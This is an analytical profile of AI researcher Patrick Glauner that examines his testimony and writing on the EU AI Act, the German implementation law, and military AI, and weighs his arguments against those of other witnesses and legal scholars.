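Glauner has long described AI as the automation of human decisions. The definition fits his doctoral research, in which a program automated part of the decision about whom to inspect. It also raises the question of what happens to the people who used to decide. In a blog post for TH Deggendorf from around 2020, he responded to a hip-hop song in which robots replace everyone. He wrote that software would take over dull, repetitive tasks and people would move on to more complex, creative and better-paid work, as they had since the start of the industrial revolution. He also argued that nobody could stop this, because countries were competing with one another.

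By July 2026 his tone was sharper. Elektroniknet quoted him in the headline of an interview about engineers and computer scientists, *Wer KI nutzt, ersetzt jene, die sie nicht nutzen* ("Those who use AI replace those who do not"). He recommends AI skills and practical experience to people starting their careers, both of which a university of applied sciences sets out to teach.

In 2020 he expected workers to move up together, but in his later remark, some displace others. The remark is sensible advice for an individual engineer, but it leaves open how many engineers companies will need once each gets more done. If demand for their work does not grow as fast as their output, some engineers who use AI will lose their jobs too.

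## Expert witness and adviser on AI policy, 2021 to 2026

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, an EU-wide law on artificial intelligence. On 6 May the EU affairs committees of the German Bundestag and the French National Assembly held a joint session on the draft. Glauner, appearing as an expert witness, told the members that AI did not need a law of its own. According to the Deggendorf Institute of Technology press release *Deggendorf expertise in demand in the Bundestag* (2021), he was also deputy head of the Bavarian branch of the KI Bundesverband, the AI companies' association.

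He then turned his evidence into a book chapter, *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (Glauner, 2022). He argues that the draft was unnecessary and would make it "almost impossible" to use or develop AI in areas such as healthcare. He discloses that he advises companies on AI, but cites the KI Bundesverband in support without mentioning his post there.

### Four objections to the draft

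The Commission had modelled the draft on EU product safety law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) sorts its rules into four levels of risk. The draft banned a few uses, such as certain kinds of manipulation. It set heavy duties for high-risk systems and lighter ones for limited-risk systems. For everything else, governments would only encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

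Glauner objects first to the definition of AI. The draft counted software as AI if its developers had used a technique from an annexed list and it could produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. The list included machine learning, logic-based methods and "statistical approaches". Glauner argues that computing a mean is a statistical procedure, so any program that averages numbers would count as AI, and that every company that used software would therefore face unforeseeable risks.

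Glauner's example does expose loose drafting, although he ignores the second condition. But the alarming consequence does not follow, because a program that averages numbers would normally have fallen into the lowest risk level, where the draft imposed no duties. The definition's breadth would have mattered only if someone used an average for a high-risk purpose, such as deciding who gets a loan. Elsewhere in the chapter, Glauner recommends that lawmakers regulate such uses "without any reference to AI", which a definition covering almost any software comes close to doing.

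The final Act, passed in 2024, drops the list of techniques and defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce its outputs. The system may adapt after its release, but need not. According to the preamble, the definition should not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so ordinary averaging should no longer count as AI. The words "machine-based" also close a gap that Glauner had noticed in the draft, which covered only software and would have excluded AI built purely in hardware.

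His second objection is that existing law already covers the risky uses. Medicine, aviation and nuclear power each have their own rules, which apply largely regardless of the technique inside a product. In his view, a further law across all sectors would cause disputes over who is responsible and create duplicate or contradictory duties, for instance in automated lending. This is persuasive for products that already have a specialised regulator, but less so for software that ranks job applicants or marks exams, which has no such regulator. Glauner concedes that there may be "a few novel use cases" that existing law does not cover, but he does not check how many of the draft's high-risk uses are among them.

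The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius partly agree with him. They find that the bans on manipulation added little to existing EU consumer law, but they think this is because the bans were too narrow. The draft prohibited subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups only where someone used them to distort a person's behaviour and physical or psychological harm was likely. The Commission's example was an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers work for longer than is safe. Glauner reads the same article as so broad that it might outlaw a search engine with an unrepresentative database. The legal scholars' reading fits the text better, because such a search engine uses no subliminal technique and isn't built to distort behaviour.

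The third objection is to the duties for high-risk systems, which companies would have to document and register in an EU database, reporting any serious incidents. Glauner compares this to running a nuclear power plant or developing an aircraft. The comparison partly weakens his case, since companies do build aircraft under such rules. The objection also fits poorly with his second one. If existing law already regulates medical products thoroughly, their makers must be used to such paperwork, and the new duties would be a costly duplication but hardly impossible to meet.

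He adds that authorities would need access to companies' data and systems, and that the Commission would have to invest "hundreds of billions of euros" in infrastructure to handle them, but he gives no calculation for this figure. In the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), a committee report on the German law that implements the Act, the opposition party AfD puts the extra cost at 49 million euros a year. If all 27 member states spent that much, they would take about 150 years to reach 200 billion. His figure therefore looks far too high, even though the comparison is rough because the final Act differs from the draft and Glauner had technical infrastructure in mind as well as staff.

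Glauner also worried about regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can test a new system under a regulator's supervision. He feared that companies would have to hand over all their data and models, and asked who would be liable if these leaked.

Finally, he predicts that American and Chinese companies would gain. He points to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which was partly meant to limit the power of American cloud providers. In his account it helped them, because they could afford the lawyers and engineers needed to comply. This is plausible, since a fixed cost weighs more on a small company than on a large one, but the same advantage would help a large German manufacturer. His evidence on the GDPR is a newspaper opinion piece, and for the claim that Chinese companies could push out European ones "in every sector" he cites a general book on AI competition.

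### A European institute like CERN

Glauner also criticises the draft for omitting, among other things, liability, transitional periods, military uses and social networks, where he sees a real danger of AI influencing society. Instead of regulation, he wants the EU to spend on training, joint projects between universities and companies, and a top research institution modelled on CERN. He cites a news report on an earlier call for a "CERN for AI" in the European Parliament, but devotes only one sentence to the idea and does not discuss the institution's budget, location or research. CERN exists largely because no European country could pay for its accelerators alone, so for the comparison to work, he would have to name the equipment that AI researchers need to share.

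His model for the rest is Bavaria's Hightech Agenda, a state programme for research and technology. He lists a project between TH Deggendorf and a start-up among its successes. As a professor there, he knows the programme well, but his university is also one of those that benefit from it.

A year later, on 5 and 6 May 2022, the Luxembourg parliament launched a scientific service for its members and invited several experts on different subjects. Glauner spoke about the opportunities of AI and again warned of "massive overregulation", according to Technische Hochschule Deggendorf's *THD-Expertise auch in Luxemburg gefragt* (2022). He was proud of having advised three national parliaments within a year, two of them in the same session.

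### The Bundestag hearing of May 2024

When the Bundestag's digital committee invited Glauner on 15 May 2024, the European Parliament had already approved the AI Act in March, and EU governments were due to do so the following week. The committee wanted to know how Germany should implement the act and, above all, who should supervise it.

The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), the verbatim record, shows that Glauner was still convinced that nobody needed the Act, because AI did not operate in a legal vacuum. He said the text had grown from 120 to 450 pages and the boundary between AI and other software was still very vague. His criticism of the boundary is fair, given that the definition is built on "varying levels of autonomy", but it is milder than his 2021 complaint that the draft covered nearly everything.

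With the Act now in place, he asked for cheap and practical implementation that left room for innovation. Companies were making investment decisions for years ahead and needed to know quickly which authority was responsible for them. He thought no single AI authority could handle everything, because AI is always part of an application, for example in farming or mechanical engineering, and a supervisor has to understand that field. He therefore wanted the existing market surveillance authorities, which check whether products obey the law, to learn about AI and provide standards and checklists. He did not want data protection or consumer protection bodies in charge, and cited the GDPR as a warning because companies could not rely on even the German states to apply it in the same way.

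The witnesses spoke in alphabetical order, so most of the disagreement is between prepared positions. Lina Ehrig of the vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, spoke before Glauner. She said that people encounter AI when a company checks their credit or a telephone hotline analyses their emotions, and that the Act gives them a right to complain. She wanted consumer representatives to take part in official investigations of systems that may violate consumer rights, as well as an independent advisory board and one office that would handle a complaint from start to finish. Her proposals were more limited than what Glauner was warning against. Asked which body should lead, Ehrig leaned towards the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as electricity and telecommunications.

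David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, contradicted Glauner more directly. He saw hardly any alternative to central supervision at federal level, though the states could perhaps advise and run sandboxes. He also argued that under the constitution Germany could supervise AI through a federal authority or through the states, but that a federal centre of expertise working with state authorities would unlawfully mix the two. Many of the market surveillance authorities that Glauner wanted to use belong to the states.

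Business representatives also wanted more centralisation than Glauner did. Robert Kilian, a board member of the KI Bundesverband, recommended an existing federal authority such as the Bundesnetzagentur as supervisor, with specialised bodies like the financial regulator BaFin keeping their own fields. Like Glauner, he cited the GDPR, but he used it to argue for a single supervisor, because founders had told him that data protection authorities were stricter in Berlin and Hamburg than in Munich. His argument is better, because the inconsistency Glauner complained of comes at least partly from splitting the work among the states, and supervision by state product authorities could easily reproduce it.

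In answer to questions, Glauner said he thought Germany would have enough AI specialists in the medium term, but that most of them should work in industry and research. To recruit some of them, he said, authorities would have to stop hiring people with master's degrees at the pay grade below the one their degree merits. He added that open-source projects, which depend heavily on volunteers, might need public money to pay for the checks the Act requires. He suggested that SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, run a competition to find the best organisations to test AI systems.

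He expected more harm from private lawsuits than from authorities banning products, because law firms were already using fear of the Act to advertise on LinkedIn. He also wanted the government to review the Act constantly and, if necessary, press for its repeal. He said it was out of date the moment legislators passed it. Language models, for example, were not in the first draft, and legislators had to add them later.

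### One contact point or many authorities

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the government bill published by the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber of the German states. Germany missed that deadline, and its cabinet approved the bill only on 10 February 2026. The bill made the Bundesnetzagentur the central supervisor and set up a coordination centre there. BaFin and other specialised bodies remained responsible for their fields, as did 16 state authorities in areas such as education and social services, according to KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), a summary for its members.

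The committee heard ten witnesses on 23 March. The governing CDU/CSU had proposed Glauner and the representatives of two industry associations, according to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026). In his written evidence, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026), Glauner praises the bill for adding no national requirements to those of the Act. He also welcomes the use of existing authorities and notes that most of the new posts are at the higher grade, which he had asked for two years earlier.

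His main criticism is that the structure is fragmented. He writes that a start-up or global AI company choosing which EU country to enter first will prefer one with a single contact point, or "one-stop shop", to one where it must work out who is responsible and may then have to negotiate with several regulators at once. He does not name a country that does better. In his view, the need for a coordination centre shows that dividing responsibility among regulators is inherently problematic.

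This fits only partly with what he had said in 2024. He can support a single contact point for companies without supporting a single authority, because specialist regulators could still carry out the examinations. But supervision by sector, which he had recommended, means dealing with several regulators, and almost any such system needs someone to coordinate it. He seems to have moved towards the position of Kilian and the other business representatives without saying so.

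The bill also did more to give companies a central point of contact than his comparison suggests. In a discussion published by the Science Media Center, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker credited the government with trying to concentrate as much as possible at the Bundesnetzagentur. KI Bundesverband's *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) welcomes the coordination centre as the first clear contact for companies. Glauner's objection is strongest for products in fields that the states supervise, where a central point of contact cannot guarantee that 16 authorities reach the same decision.

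He had also become more sceptical about sandboxes. In 2024 he had called them a step in the right direction and urged the government to start early, as Spain had done in 2022. He noted even then that a sandbox does not relax the Act's requirements, although the authority can refrain from imposing fines. In 2026 he concluded from this that sandboxes involve a lot of work for little benefit. He said that experience abroad confirmed this, but he cited no studies and gave no figures. At the 2024 hearing Nicole Büttner-Thiel, of the German start-up association, had been more hopeful. She wanted sandboxes to admit a whole company at once, because a start-up often changes its product and cannot seek approval for every version. Her proposal addresses the workload he criticised in 2026.

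His consultancy gives him a business interest here too, and he says in his evidence that he advises companies and governments on regulation. His clients would benefit from lighter rules, but a consultant can also earn money from complicated ones.

### The German law and the EU's changes

The committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026 with the votes of the governing CDU/CSU and SPD. The AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. The AfD complained of a bureaucracy spread over six federal and 16 state authorities, while the Greens thought the supervision too weak and not independent enough. The full Bundestag was to vote the next evening. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, was pleased that companies would finally know who was responsible for what (*Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, 2026). The law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche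 Intelligenz* (2026), is dated 22 July and appeared in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) on 28 July, almost a year after the deadline for naming authorities.

The amendments partly addressed Glauner's criticism. The coordination centre can now offer training and recommendations for inspections on its own initiative, and a committee of federal and state authorities is to keep their decisions consistent. The recommendations are not binding, which may be how the coalition avoided the constitutional problem that Roth-Isigkeit had described. The government must review the structure within 18 months and again within three years, when it must also ask companies how practical they find it. In an accompanying resolution, the coalition kept the one-stop shop as a goal, as far as the federal system allows. Other witnesses had asked for similar changes, so it is impossible to tell how much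 Glauner's evidence contributed.

He had also wanted the EU to use its "omnibus", a package of changes to digital laws, to fundamentally question the AI Act. The Commission had proposed the package in November 2025, partly to delay the rules for high-risk systems. In June 2026, according to the Bundestag committee's report, EU governments had approved the changes to the Act in principle, and legislators hoped to finish before 2 August.

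One change concerns machinery. The Act's high-risk requirements were to apply directly to AI in machines, but under the omnibus, the Commission would instead write such requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. For machines, the EU was moving towards Glauner's 2021 recommendation to adapt the law of each sector, although the Act itself would remain in place.

### Advisory posts and AI in defence

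Glauner has also advised the European Parliament and the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the worldwide organisation of national parliaments. He sits on the scientific advisory board of Cyberagentur, a federal agency that commissions cybersecurity research. By November 2024 he was coordinating the AI committee of the International Finance Forum, according to his IFF biography.

In January 2026 Glauner gave an interview on military AI before a keynote at a defence conference in Nuremberg. *We Must Not Tie Our Own Hands* (Schindlbeck, 2026) introduces him as a professor and the managing director of skyrocket.ai. Neither Schindlbeck nor Glauner mentions whether the firm has defence clients. Because the AI Act exempts military uses, they discussed other rules, mainly proposals to ban autonomous weapons.

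Glauner opposes a ban. He thinks the public debate jumps too quickly to "killer robots", when armed forces also use AI for logistics, staff planning and analysing satellite images. He argues that terrorists and other enemies would ignore a ban, so it would restrict only Western democracies. In 2021 he argued that existing law was enough for civilian AI, and he takes the same view of the Geneva Conventions for military AI. He thinks armed forces lack the training and technical knowledge to apply them.

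He also rejects the requirement that a person approve every action, known as keeping a human in the loop. He thinks people should choose the targets and assess whether an attack is legal, but the system must then be able to act alone. Otherwise it would be too slow, and an enemy could disable it by jamming its radio link. Jamming is a serious argument for letting a weapon continue when it loses contact, but not for denying people a say while the link still works, because the situation around a target may have changed after someone chose it.

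Glauner also says that AI can reduce civilian casualties, because it does not panic or seek revenge and can select targets more precisely than people, and that it "can be built safely". He offers no evidence that it is more precise. In 2021 he had objected that the Commission could not say what "safe" meant, since many machine learning methods have built-in statistical uncertainty. The covariate shift he studied for his doctorate is another reason for caution, since a new conflict may differ from the ones a targeting system was trained on.
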